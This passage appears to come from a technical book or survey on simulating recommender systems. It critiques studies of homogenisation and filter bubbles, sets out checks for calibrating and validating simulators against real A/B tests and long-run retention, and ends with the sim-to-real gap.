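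Here $P_{ui}$ is the known part, $Q_{ui}$ is the unknown part, and $k_{ui}$ is the known share, which averages 0.98. At every step, each user picks the item with the highest known utility after a discount for its position in the list. No user consumes the same item twice.

The simulation compares six recommenders:

- Popularity gives everyone the same list, with the most consumed items first.
- Content filtering learns which attributes each user tends to pick.
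- Matrix factorisation infers hidden traits of users and items from the record of who consumed what.
- Social filtering favours items that a user's connections have consumed.
- Random puts the items in random order.
- Ideal ranks the items by the user's true utility.

Each run starts with a period in which users see only the newest items, in random order. Under single training, this period lasts 50 steps, after which the recommender trains once and makes recommendations for another 50. Under repeated training, it lasts 10 steps, and the recommender retrains at each of the next 90 steps, using all the data recorded so far. The simulator mixes new items into every list to represent what people find without the recommender. Chaney and colleagues ran each version with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

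To measure homogenisation, they paired each user with the user who was most similar according to the recommender's estimates. They then calculated the Jaccard index of the two users' items, the same measure of overlap used in the study of generative recommenders described earlier. They subtracted from this the index that the same two users would have had with the ideal recommender.

When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap kept growing. Users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal recommender generally overlapped most with their partners.

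The paper's title says that this feedback loop "decreases utility", which is more than the results establish. Users can do worse than they would with a perfect recommender and still do much better than with random lists. Overlap is also linked to lost utility, but it need not cause the loss. A recommender that misjudges someone's tastes gives that person poor recommendations and also shows them the same items as people with different tastes.

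The two schedules differ in more than retraining. The single-training recommender learns from 5,000 choices before it recommends anything, compared with 1,000 for the other. Afterwards it can recommend only the 500 items that existed when it trained. Since users never repeat an item, they gradually use up their best matches among those 500, which may be why the overlap fell back. A cleaner control would retrain at every step on choices from a second, identical population that sees only random lists. The two versions would then differ only in whether the recommender had influenced its own training data.

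In *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues admire the study for isolating this mechanism, but they say its result describes a model, not a real platform.

### The line that reversed the comparison

Winecoff and colleagues, who had developed the T-RECS software package for simulating recommenders, rebuilt the simulation and ran 400 trials instead of ten. At first, they paired each user with the person whose true tastes were most similar, because these pairs stay the same throughout a run and for every recommender. This pairing method differs from the original's by one line of code among hundreds. The original pairs users based on the recommender's estimates, so the pairs can change whenever the recommender retrains.

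When users were paired by their true tastes, the ideal recommender made them more alike than matrix factorisation and content filtering did, and far more alike than random lists did. When they were paired by the recommender's estimates of their tastes, the ideal recommender homogenised them least, as in the original study.

For example, suppose users A and B love jazz, while C and D love rock. An algorithm wrongly groups A with C and B with D, and gives each pair one shared list. The ideal recommender would give one list to the jazz fans and another to the rock fans.

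| Pairs compared | Overlap under the algorithm | Overlap under the ideal recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Most alike by the algorithm's estimates | 1 | 0 |
| Most alike by true tastes | 0 | 1 |
| All six possible pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both ways of choosing the most similar partner match people who get the same items from one of the two systems. Overlap between people with the same tastes is also not obviously harmful, since a good recommender should produce it.

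Comparing all pairs of users avoids the problem, and Chaney and colleagues came close to this by also pairing users at random. With random pairs too, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal did. Popularity had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The finding about the whole population therefore doesn't depend on the disputed line, but the finding about similar users does.

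The replication took months, although Winecoff and colleagues considered the original description highly detailed. That description gave the length of a run as 1,000 intervals, while both training schedules add up to 100. It also left unclear whether a new item stayed in a user's list after the simulator inserted it. According to *T-RECS*, the team tried many plausible readings and kept the one whose results best matched the original. This is a sensible way to reconstruct a study, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence that the result is robust. The results under the rejected readings would have been more informative about robustness.

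### Four simulations that measure different things

Winecoff and colleagues also examined why simulations of "filter bubbles", in which users see an ever narrower range of content, seem to contradict each other. They compared Chaney and colleagues' study with three others: Jiang and colleagues' study, in which a user's interest in an item grows with each click; *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020); and *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019).

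| Simulation | What it measures | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Overlap between the items of two users | Repeated training makes users too alike |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Change in each user's mix of genres, and the gap between men's and women's mixes | The loop favours popular items and draws women's profiles towards the male majority |
| Jiang and colleagues | Distance of one user's interests from where they began | Interests drift anyway, and the policy affects the speed |
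| Aridor and colleagues | Distance between items that a user consumes one after another | Users narrow their own consumption, and recommendations reduce this |

Some of these measures rise with any change in a user's tastes, not only with narrowing. Mansoury and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. If a user moves from equal amounts of drama and comedy to 90% drama, the divergence from the original mix is 0.51. If the user moves the other way, from 90% drama to equal amounts, it is 0.37, although the user's viewing has become more varied. The distance that Jiang and colleagues use counts a growing dislike as much as a growing interest.

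Aridor and colleagues explain how people could narrow their consumption without any recommender. In their model, users choose 20 items from 200 arranged in a circle, without knowing how much they will like each one. Trying an item tells them something about its neighbours. In a four-item version, a user who initially expects a value of 0 from every item tries one and finds it is worth 0.5. The user then expects 0.25 from each neighbour and 0.125 from the item opposite, so a neighbour is the natural next choice. If the first item is worth −0.5, a user who doesn't mind risk tries the opposite item next. A sufficiently risk-averse user still picks a neighbour, because its value is less uncertain.

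The recommender in this model knows the part of each item's value that all users share. Telling users about it leads them to try more distant items, but some homogenisation is almost inevitable because everyone receives the same information and is drawn to the same items. Recommendations still raised average utility, although by less when users could learn a lot from neighbouring items. Among risk-neutral users without recommendations, those with the most varied consumption tended to be worse off, because they moved on to different items when they were disappointed, so variety was not a reliable sign of welfare in this model.

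Aridor and colleagues also calculated the Jaccard index between users, and found that it was highest with recommendations and lowest without them. This is the only measure their simulation shares with Chaney and colleagues', and in both, recommendations make users more alike. Each user's consumption can become more varied at the same time, which resolves part of the apparent conflict. Winecoff and colleagues caution that the rest is hard to reconcile because the simulations also differ in how they represent items, users and recommendations.

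Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) later tried to separate the two effects in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*. They place genres on a line and define inter-user diversity as the variance of users' average genres, and intra-user diversity as the average variance within each user's consumption. The filter-bubble effect is inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, while homogenisation is the inverse of the standard deviation of everything users consumed. In their simulation, recommendations based on past consumption reduced the filter-bubble effect by bringing users' averages closer together, but hardly changed the variety within each user's consumption. Recommending the most consumed items from every genre also increased that variety.

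These definitions are clearer, but researchers still have to choose between them. Suppose one user consumes two items at −1 on the line and another consumes two at +1. If both users instead consume the same two items, one at −1 and one at +1, the overall standard deviation is still 1. The homogenisation measure of Anwar and colleagues therefore stays the same, while the Jaccard index rises from 0 to 1.

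### When users narrow at every level of use

The Amazon shopping simulation described earlier produced a pattern called the diversity paradox, in which individual shoppers buy a wider range of products while purchases overall concentrate on fewer items. Barlacchi and colleagues re-examined this pattern in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, using purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They simulated eight recommenders that retrained monthly for two years. Users followed recommendations with a fixed probability $\eta$ of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and each setting was run five times.

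Barlacchi and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient for each user, measuring how unevenly consumption was spread over the items in the user's history. At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had much more even consumption under all eight recommenders. On Amazon, the differences were small, and some recommenders had the opposite effect at middling values of $\eta$. But over time, individual consumption became less even at every fixed value of $\eta$ in both datasets. The researchers concluded that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

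That conclusion doesn't follow, because consumption also grew more uneven when $\eta$ was 0 and nobody followed the recommender. Suppose an evenness score falls from 0.7 to 0.5 without recommendations and from 0.8 to 0.6 with them. Evenness falls in both cases, but the recommender raises it by 0.1 throughout. The curves Barlacchi and colleagues report have roughly this pattern, since $\eta$ mainly changed their level and not their trend. Comparing end states with and without recommendations measures the recommender's effect, while the trend over time also includes changes that would have happened anyway. In this model, users would often have repeated past choices without the recommender, because many of the items they consider when choosing for themselves come from their own history.

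The trend may also be partly an artefact of the measure. If a listener alternates between a favourite artist and artists they have never played before, the Gini coefficient of their history is 0 after two plays, 0.41 after 20 and 0.49 after 200, although the habit never changes. A coefficient calculated over a lengthening history can therefore rise quickly and then level off, as the Last.fm curves did. Calculating it separately for each month, with the same number of plays per user, would remove this effect.

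People can also spread their consumption evenly without consuming widely. Someone who plays two artists equally often has a coefficient of 0, as does someone who plays a hundred equally often. Barlacchi and colleagues found that SpectralCF, one of their eight recommenders, made individual consumption on Last.fm more even without leading listeners to new artists. They describe this change as a reallocation of attention, not exploration.

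The results for users as a group depended on the dataset. On Amazon, moving from $\eta = 0$ to $\eta = 1$ with SpectralCF raised the Gini coefficient across items from 0.71 to 0.95, and three recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users. On Last.fm, the overlap rose by 15% at most. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Last.fm's sparser data, which covers 9,254 artists for 366 users, while the Amazon data covers 1,448 products for 1,021 shoppers. A modeller who had used only one dataset could have drawn too general a conclusion. The problem extends beyond this study, since *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that MovieLens, Amazon and Last.fm data dominate attempts to reproduce recommender research.

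### Does the best recommender stay the best?

A simulation can also be used to rank recommenders, but the ranking may not hold in a different simulated environment. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* introduces RecLab, a package for testing this, and uses it to compare eleven recommenders in six environments. One environment is a smaller version of Chaney and colleagues' platform, and another takes its users' tastes from MovieLens ratings. In the main experiments, each recommender trained on an initial set of ratings and was scored on how well it predicted ratings hidden from it. It then made recommendations and retrained as new ratings arrived, in ten trials per environment.

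In all six environments, recommenders with better initial scores tended to get higher ratings from users later. In the studies mentioned earlier, by contrast, such scores poorly predicted the results of live experiments. RecLab's initial ratings came from user–item pairs drawn uniformly at random, whereas a real log contains mostly items that an earlier policy recommended. The result suggests that the scores work reasonably well on unbiased data, which few platforms have.

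The ranking of individual recommenders was less stable. In one environment, where users' tastes were fixed, recommending the most popular items did no better than recommending at random. In the environment mentioned earlier that combines growing interest with boredom, the popularity recommender improved steadily, while a neural network called CF-NADE did worse than it had with fixed tastes.

The popularity recommender's ratings improved because it changed its users' tastes. Every topic started with an average appeal of about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and two topics averaged more than 4.5 by the end. The recommender would probably have stayed close to random performance if it had been judged by users' original tastes. It therefore earned higher ratings by making users easier to please, as in the earlier gossip feed example.

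The amount of starting data mattered too. Bayes MF, a matrix-factorisation method that tunes itself, was among the best performers with 100,000 initial ratings, but with only 1,000 it did worse than a simpler version with fixed settings. Adding some random exploration to the recommendations helped Bayes MF but not the simpler method. This experiment was run only once, so the reversal may be due to chance.

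### Checks to run before trusting a result

These cases suggest a procedure that would have caught most of the problems, often with little extra work. The first step is to run the same world with no recommender, with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender, and to report utility under each. If Chaney and colleagues had reported utility relative to random recommendations as well as to the ideal, readers could have seen whether the recommender left users worse off. Baselines can also be flawed. Chaney and colleagues found that they had to put items with equal scores in random order, because otherwise the random recommender gained an unfair advantage early on. RecLab's "oracle" always picks the item with the highest current rating and doesn't plan ahead, so a policy that does plan could beat it when tastes change.

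Policies should also face the same random events. In each T-RECS trial, all recommenders served the same users and items, with the same utilities. *CoSimRec* (2026), which simulates coordinated attempts to promote content, similarly keeps the rules for users' responses and the schedule of seeds fixed across conditions. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, and the results of two policies have a correlation of $\rho$ across $n$ shared seeds, the standard error of the difference between them is

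$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation across runs, $s$, is 10 and one policy is better by 3. With ten independent runs of each policy, the standard error of the difference is 4.5, which is too large to detect that difference reliably. If shared seeds produce a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 1.4, which would otherwise take 100 runs of each policy. Setting one seed at the start is not enough, because the two simulations stop using the random numbers in the same order as soon as a user chooses differently. Giving each user a separate stream for each kind of random event is safer.

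More seeds would have shown whether the reversal in RecLab was real. It also matters to report the spread between runs. The T-RECS team could not tell whether small differences between their results and the original figures came from chance or from a mistake in their code, because the original reported only averages. Extra runs often take little time. All the trials in the team's replication of Chaney and colleagues took less than three hours on a laptop.

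The length of the run can change how the recommenders rank. AutoRec, another neural network in RecLab, was barely better than random at the first step but soon matched the best recommenders, once it had data from its own recommendations. Plotting the whole run shows when the ranking changes, and doubling the length shows whether it changes again. The retraining schedule needs to be varied too. Barlacchi and colleagues retrained every month in all their simulations, so we don't know whether weekly retraining would have concentrated purchases faster.

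In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, a useful parameter sweep would vary how much the share of utility known to users differs from item to item, because this variation makes users uncertain about which items suit them. Cutting the average share from 98% to 50% would change almost nothing, because it would shrink the known utility of all items alike and leave their order the same. The original simulation set the variation close to zero, so users already know which items suit them, and the recommender can influence them only by moving items up or down the list. The sweep would show whether the feedback loop still does harm when users have something to learn from recommendations.

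Averaging over a parameter sweep can also hide how the results depend on the parameters. Aridor and colleagues tried 900 combinations of four parameters, and for most results they varied one parameter and averaged over the others. But they reported the link between variety and welfare separately by risk aversion. With recommendations, the two were unrelated among risk-neutral users but positively related among very risk-averse ones. Averaging over risk aversion would have made the link look weak for everyone.

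Every simulation should report several outcome measures, including some that other studies use, as Winecoff and colleagues recommend. If Chaney and colleagues had reported both ways of pairing users, readers would have seen that the answer depended on the pairing. The modeller should still name one main measure before running the simulation, because with enough measures, one will probably support any given conclusion. It also helps to work out by hand what a higher value means. When the T-RECS team added creators who adapt to their audience, they switched to the average distance between users' typical items, because the Jaccard index cannot detect two creators whose work is becoming more similar. The distance rose, and they took this as a sign that users were becoming more alike, but a larger distance means users are further apart.

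The simulation should also be run with different rules for users' behaviour. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues (2020) in which replacing a softmax with a model of less than fully rational choice significantly changed the predicted diversity. RecLab's pair of environments, identical except that tastes are fixed in one and change in the other, is a good example of how to run such a test. Someone who ran only the version with changing tastes might have concluded that popularity is a sound basis for recommendations.

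Finally, the modeller should publish the code, as the T-RECS team and Barlacchi and colleagues did. Chaney and colleagues' code would have shown how they paired users and what happened to new items. Published code also lets others repeat a study exactly before they change it. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* finds that most reproducibility studies don't strictly aim for exact repetition. Code can run without an error message and still be wrong, so it needs tests with known answers. Two copies of the same policy with the same seeds should give identical results, and if users ignore the recommender completely, switching to a different one should not change what they consume.

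## Checking a simulator against real behaviour

A simulator can pass every test with a known answer even if its simulated users behave unlike the platform's real users. The modeller therefore also has to compare it with records of real behaviour, in two steps. Calibration sets the simulator's parameters so that its output matches recorded data. Validation then checks the calibrated simulator against data not used in the fitting. For example, a modeller might choose the softmax temperature and exit threshold that best reproduce clicks and departures from January to June, then check how well the simulator predicts those in July.

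Calibration and validation can use the same measure of error, as *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (2019) points out, so they must use different data. If the July prediction is poor and the modeller adjusts the exit rule until the prediction improves, July has become calibration data, and validation needs data from another month.

### Many settings fit the same data

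*Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016) distinguishes micro-calibration, which uses records of individuals, from macro-calibration, which uses totals. Totals are less informative because different behaviour can add up to the same number. A 5% click rate could mean that every user clicks on 5% of what they see, or that a tenth of users click on half of it and the rest never click. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020) calls matching a set of summary statistics a weak form of calibration for this reason. Adding realism can make the problem worse because even a slightly more complex model may need far more data to calibrate, as *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases* (2018) discusses.

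A partial remedy is to make the simulator match several patterns at once. *Agent-Based Modelling for Urban Analytics* (2022) argues that matching a single pattern at a single scale is not enough when patterns at different scales interact. ContextSim, the simulator in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (April 2026), gives each language-model agent a daily schedule that determines when, where and why it opens the app. Checking only film preferences would have made these schedules look unimportant. When they were removed, agents' accuracy at recognising films their human counterparts had seen fell only from 82% to 80%, but the correlation between simulated and real activity at different times of day fell from 0.94 to 0.31.

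### Fitting hidden states with RecSim NG

Calibration is harder when the model depends on something the log does not record, such as satisfaction. *RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google simulator that can estimate such hidden states. Unlike most simulators, which can only generate sequences of events, it can also calculate how probable a recorded sequence is under a given model. It can then search for the parameters that make the real records most probable.

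Let $y_u$ be the record of user $u$, $z_u$ the user's hidden states, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The aim is to find

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_u \log \int p_\theta(y_u, z_u)\, dz_u.$$

The integral covers every possible history of hidden states, which is usually too many to calculate directly. A method called Monte Carlo expectation–maximisation alternates between two steps instead:

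1. Using the current parameters, draw hidden states that could plausibly have produced each user's record.
2. Adjust the parameters to make the records and the drawn states more probable together.

Mladenov and colleagues demonstrate this on users with fixed but hidden interests. A user's satisfaction tends to rise when the best item on the current list suits them better than the best item on the previous one, and to fall when it suits them less. How much it changes depends on a hidden sensitivity that differs between users. In the softmax, each item's score is its closeness to the user's interests plus the user's satisfaction, and choosing nothing scores zero. If the list has one item, with a closeness of −1, a user with a satisfaction of 2 picks it 73% of the time. A user with a satisfaction of −3 picks it 2% of the time and has practically left.

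The method recovered the correct parameters, but the data came from a simulation with the same rules, in which satisfaction was directly observable. This is a useful check on the software because it shows that the fitting works when the model is right. It provides no evidence that real satisfaction follows these rules. Mladenov and colleagues say that transfer to real platforms is not their main concern.

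The data was also unusually informative because the simulated policy chose its lists at random. If the best item on every list had suited the user equally well, satisfaction would never have changed, and any value for the sensitivity would have fitted the data. Real logs come from policies designed to keep quality high, so they may contain little of the variation needed to estimate the sensitivity.

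Other researchers have fitted user models to real logs. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses logged sign-up sessions and what people played afterwards to model how new YouTube Music users respond to questions about their tastes. *PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fits three hidden psychological states to represent fatigue, mood and shifting preferences, and compares the simulated states with reference states inferred from logs. Logs do not record fatigue, so a close match is only as informative as the model used to infer the reference states.

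### Six checks, from weak to strong

*Validation* can mean anything from checking that the simulated user's output makes sense to predicting the result of a live experiment. *UserArena* (October 2026), a benchmark built with data from one of Asia's largest shopping platforms, covers most of this range. It contains 64,729 sessions by 11,010 users, with a reconstruction of what was on the screen before each action. Its checks, in order of strength, are:

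1. Valid actions: can the shop carry out what the simulated user does? Clicking on an item that isn't on the screen fails.
2. Next action: given a real situation, does the simulator do what the person did next? A click has to be on the same item. The accuracy score leaves out scrolling and gives every other type of action equal weight.
3. Whole sessions: when the simulator continues on its own, are its sessions as long as real ones, and do its users make similar decisions after opening an item's page?
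4. Differences between user groups: do frequent visitors, keen buyers and people with broad tastes differ from other users in the same ways as in reality?
5. Aggregate outcomes: does the simulator reproduce the overall click rate, the rate of adding items to the basket, and the share of sessions that end in a purchase?
6. The effect of changing the policy: if the platform switches from one policy to another, does the simulated outcome change by as much as the real one?

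The first check, whether simulated actions are valid, mainly catches broken software, since a program that clicked on visible items at random would also pass. RecAgent, an early language-model simulator, produced valid actions more than 99% of the time when running freely in this shop, but predicted only 15% of next actions correctly.

Next-action accuracy also rewards simulated users for being too predictable. The earlier softmax user picks one of three items, with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A simulator with exactly these probabilities makes the same pick as the real user 51% of the time, while one that always picks the best item does so 67% of the time. If a new policy raises the utility of the second item from 1 to 1.5, the real user's chance of picking it rises from 24% to 35%, but the higher-scoring simulator predicts no change.

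Whole sessions are a harder test because each simulated action affects what the user sees next. A small bias towards opening one more item barely affects next-action accuracy, but it can make every session too long. Such errors need to be measured directly, because asking people whether a session looks real can miss them. When three annotators compared 200 real sessions with simulated ones from the best simulator in UserArena, they identified the simulated session 39% of the time, picked the wrong one 26% of the time, and were unsure otherwise. They could not see whether the simulated users bought too much on average.

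Differences between groups matter for welfare. A simulator may match the overall click rate while giving every user the same rate, and it then can't be used to identify the worst-off users or predict who will leave.

A simulator can also match an aggregate outcome closely without predicting how it will change. Suppose the real click rate is 5.0% under the old policy and 5.5% under the new one. A simulator that gives 5.2% under both is never wrong by more than 0.3 points, but it misses the entire effect. One that gives 8.0% and 8.5% is better for choosing between the policies, because it predicts the difference correctly even though both rates are 3 points too high.

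### Eight simulators and one live experiment

UserArena includes one check of the sixth kind. The platform had run a production A/B test of two ranking policies, and the researchers ran the same two policies on simulated users. They assigned 5,000 users to each policy and gave every simulator the same users and catalogue. The outcome was clicks divided by the number of times items appeared on screen. They divided the simulated effect by the real one, so a ratio of 1 means the two effects were the same size.

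Five of the simulators are versions of the same small language model, each trained for the task. The best of these, On-Policy Trajectory Distillation (OPTD), comes from UserArena. During training, a teacher model receives a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole session and corrects the simulator's own attempts. The first three columns of figures below come from tests on single sessions.

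| Simulator | Next action right | Error in click rate (percentage points) | Match between user groups (1 = perfect) | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 32% | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.713 |
| STA | 29% | 10.8 | 0.80 | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 2.3 | 0.74 | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 19% | 2.8 | 0.73 | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 25% | 10.5 | 0.64 | 0.020 |

Customer-R1 had the second-best next-action accuracy, about one percentage point below OPTD's, and the second-smallest error in click rate, but it predicted less than a fifth of the new policy's real effect. A modeller who checked only accuracy or click rate would have trusted the simulator and concluded that the new policy had almost no effect.

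The weaker checks were still somewhat informative. Ranking these five simulators by the match between user groups, or by the error in session length, gives exactly the same order as ranking them by policy effect. Ranking by next-action accuracy gives nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.8. The click rate was the poorest guide, with a correlation of 0.4, even though the policy effect itself concerned clicks. Five simulators and one experiment are too few to establish which check is most useful, but these results are a reason to look at sessions and groups before totals.

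The other three simulators were language models without special training. The small model underlying the five had a ratio of 0.004, so it hardly reacted to the policy change. Two much stronger general-purpose models from OpenAI, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overreacted, with ratios of 1.576 and 2.154. As in the customer-service conversations described earlier, a more capable model was not necessarily a better simulated user.

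All eight simulators predicted the right direction, but with only one pair of policies this is weak evidence. UserArena also gives no error bars for the ratios and does not state the size of the real effect. Both matter because small effects are hard to measure even in a simulation. Suppose the click rate is 5%, each simulated user sees 20 items, and the real effect is 0.1 percentage points. The standard error of the simulated effect is also about 0.1 points, so the ratio could easily be 0.2 in one run and 0.7 in the next. If the real effect was ten times larger, the differences in the table are probably genuine. Repeating the simulation with new seeds would show whether they are.

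The experiment also measured only clicks, not whether users were satisfied or came back. A simulator with a perfect ratio could still be wrong about whether the new policy made anyone better off.

AlignUSER matched past A/B tests well in the study by Bougie and colleagues, so its result in UserArena is surprising. The UserArena version used a model about a quarter of the size, on a different platform and with a different outcome measure, and any of these could explain the difference. A simulator validated in one setting therefore needs validating again after a change of model or platform.

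### Checks against more experiments

A stronger test would use many experiments. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) did this for shop design at the e-commerce company Shopify. They built simulated shoppers from each shop's past traffic, 600 per shop, and had them browse two versions of the shop. They compared the results with real A/B tests in 50 shops. In 77% of shops (95% confidence interval 66% to 87%), the simulation correctly predicted whether the new design would raise or lower the rate of adding items to the basket. The correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.55 (interval 0.32 to 0.72).

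These results are good enough to help decide which designs to test first, but relying on the simulation would have meant choosing the wrong version in almost a quarter of shops. Some of those errors may be due to noise in the real tests. Li and colleagues also found that the agents needed both a realistic profile and a memory of the session. When the profile was replaced with just a product to look for and instructions on when to buy, the agents predicted the right direction in 44% of shops. Without memory, the figure was 42%, and most of the agents whose behaviour diverged were stuck repeating the same actions. The changes tested were to layout and appearance, so the study does not show that such agents can predict the effect of a new recommender policy.

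The evaluation of ContextSim used 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, each comparing several recommendation strategies. For each test, ContextSim created one agent per user, using only information from before the test, and estimated the average number of pages visited under each strategy. The rank correlation between simulated and real outcomes was higher than for RecAgent, Agent4Rec or SimUSER, and the differences were statistically significant.

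It is unclear how well this correlation measures a simulator's ability to choose between policies. From the description, it appears to compare the outcomes themselves, not the differences between strategies within each test. Suppose three tests each compare two strategies, with real averages of 4.0 and 4.2 pages in the first test, 6.0 and 6.2 in the second, and 8.0 and 8.2 in the third. A simulator that swaps the two numbers in every test picks the wrong strategy each time, yet its rank correlation with the real outcomes is 0.83. With 55 such tests, it would be above 0.99. Counting how often the simulator picks the winner within a test would avoid this problem.

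The group may also have used this test set before. *SimUSER* (2025), an earlier simulator from the same group, was evaluated on 55 A/B tests too, as was AlignUSER. These are probably the same tests, in which case the group has had three chances to learn what scores well on them.

ContextSim's developers also used it to choose a recommender's settings, then deployed them. Average satisfaction was 4.24, compared with 3.82 for the original settings and 4.09 for settings chosen with SimUSER. The comparison probably wasn't simultaneous, because the figures for the older versions are identical to those in *SimUSER*, published a year earlier. Changes in the users or the catalogue could therefore account for some of the improvement. Randomly assigning users to the three versions at the same time would provide strong evidence.

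In a third study, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation*, present A/B Agent, which browses a simulated film site with posters and detail pages and gradually gets tired. Despite the name, they did not compare it with a production A/B test. Their "real-world" results are scores from the hidden-item test described earlier, which uses only old logs. The agents put five recommenders in the same order whichever of three language models they used:

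| Click rate on films | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | 23% | 9% | 29% |
| Most popular films | 31% | 19% | 45% |
| DeepFM, the best recommender | 45% | 29% | 54% |

The recommenders rank in the same order whichever language model runs the agents, but the size of the differences varies. DeepFM gets 3.3 times as many clicks as random recommendations with GPT-4o-mini, and 1.9 times as many with the other two models. Telling a trained recommender from a random one is also easy. Platforms mostly compare versions that are much more alike, and the evidence that agents can rank those correctly is weaker. The agents slightly preferred DeepFM to a similar recommender called AFN, but for films, DeepFM did better on one of the two log-based scores and AFN did better on the other.

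Most simulated effects in UserArena were too small, and the same problem occurs in simpler settings. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a language model predicted click rates for news headlines from thousands of A/B tests but recovered only 39% of the real effect. If every effect shrank by this factor, the simulator would still rank policies correctly, and a modeller could divide by 0.39 to correct the sizes. But the factor varies greatly between simulators, with ratios from 0.004 to 2.154 in UserArena, so each one needs its own comparison with real experiments. It may also vary between policies, which a single experiment cannot reveal. Amazon's *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* proposes splitting the error into components that a modeller can control separately, because the total error doesn't show what to fix.

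### Why matching a month does not settle two years

All these checks cover short periods. UserArena's longest records link up to 15 sessions by the same user and average 86 actions in total. That is long for a benchmark, but a question about long-run welfare may concern years, and small errors grow over that time.

Suppose 3.0% of users leave each month under one policy and 3.5% under another. After a month, 97.0% and 96.5% of users remain, which looks like a trivial difference. After two years the figures are 48% and 43%. To detect the difference in one month, with a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of success, a live test needs

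$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.03 \times 0.97 + 0.035 \times 0.965\,\right]}{(0.035-0.03)^2} \approx 20{,}000$$

users per arm. A large platform can easily manage that, but many datasets used for calibration are smaller. If 150 out of 5,000 users leave in a month, the 95% confidence interval for the monthly rate runs from about 2.5% to 3.5%. A simulator could use any rate in that range, and between 54% and 43% of its users would remain after two years.

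Real effects on retention can be much smaller than half a percentage point. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites one method that improved retention on a video platform by about 0.06% and another that improved next-day retention by 0.65%. Detecting a difference of 0.06 percentage points in our example would take about 1.3 million users per arm.

Data from more users would determine the first month's leaving rate, but not what happens after that month. The table below shows three rules for leaving that all fit the first month perfectly. The last column assumes a new policy that halves every monthly leaving rate.

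| Rule | Users left after 1 month | After 2 months | After 2 years | After 2 years with the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 3% chance of leaving each month | 97.0% | 94.1% | 48% | 70% |
| A tenth of users have a 30% chance each month, and the rest never leave | 97.0% | 94.9% | 90% | 90% |
| The chance starts at 3% and rises by 0.2 points each month as users get bored | 97.0% | 93.9% | 27% | 52% |

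Under all three rules, a one-month A/B test would find that 98.5% of users remain with the new policy, instead of 97.0%. A simulator based on any of the rules would therefore pass even the strongest of the six checks. But after two years, the new policy keeps more than 20 extra users in every 100 under the first and third rules, and almost none under the second. Under the second rule, the users at risk were going to leave anyway, and the policy only delays their departure.

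A longer record helps to separate the rules. After six months, 83%, 91% and 81% of users remain under the first, second and third rules respectively, so the second would be easy to recognise. The first and third are still close, and with only two months of data it would take well over 100,000 users to tell them apart reliably. Language-model agents that rarely lose interest, like those in the sales conversations described earlier, would fit none of these rules, but a test that ends after one session would not reveal that.

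Even a long log covers only situations that past policies created. If every provider in the log had at least 50 viewers, a viability threshold of 10 fits the data as well as one of 40, but the two thresholds lead to different predictions if a new policy sends some providers only 30 viewers. Similarly, if no user ever saw more than three cookery videos in a row, the log can't show how users would react to ten. Experiments that vary exposure are therefore more useful for calibration than additional ordinary logs.

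For a modeller who can't run such experiments, it is safer to keep every rule that fits the data, run each one for the full two years, and report the range of results than to pick the single best-fitting model. *Agent-Based Modelling* describes a Bayesian version, which gives each set of parameters a probability based on the data and on earlier knowledge. In the table, the new policy never leaves fewer users on the platform, so a platform that could introduce it for free would not need to know which rule is right. If the policy cost as much as keeping 10 users in every 100 is worth, the decision would depend on whether most departures come from a small group, which the platform could find out by following the same users for six months.

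## Taking a policy from the simulator to a live platform

A simulator that is accurate enough to compare two existing policies may still be unsuitable for training a new one. Training usually relies on reinforcement learning, which gradually shifts the policy towards the recommendations that earn the most reward from simulated users. The resulting policy can do well in the simulator but badly with real users, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. *Sim-to-Real Interactive Recommendation via Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* attributes such failures to user behaviour that is hard to predict and varies with the type of recommendation task.

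One cause is that a new policy puts users in situations the logs never covered. *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator of product search on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The researchers noticed that it behaved more like the real site when a policy was similar to past ones, but similar policies offered little improvement. The simulator's accuracy therefore matters most where it has the least data. For instance, if it overestimates how well users would respond to the long runs of cookery videos missing from the earlier log, a policy trained in it will probably show them.

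### Picking the best of many policies

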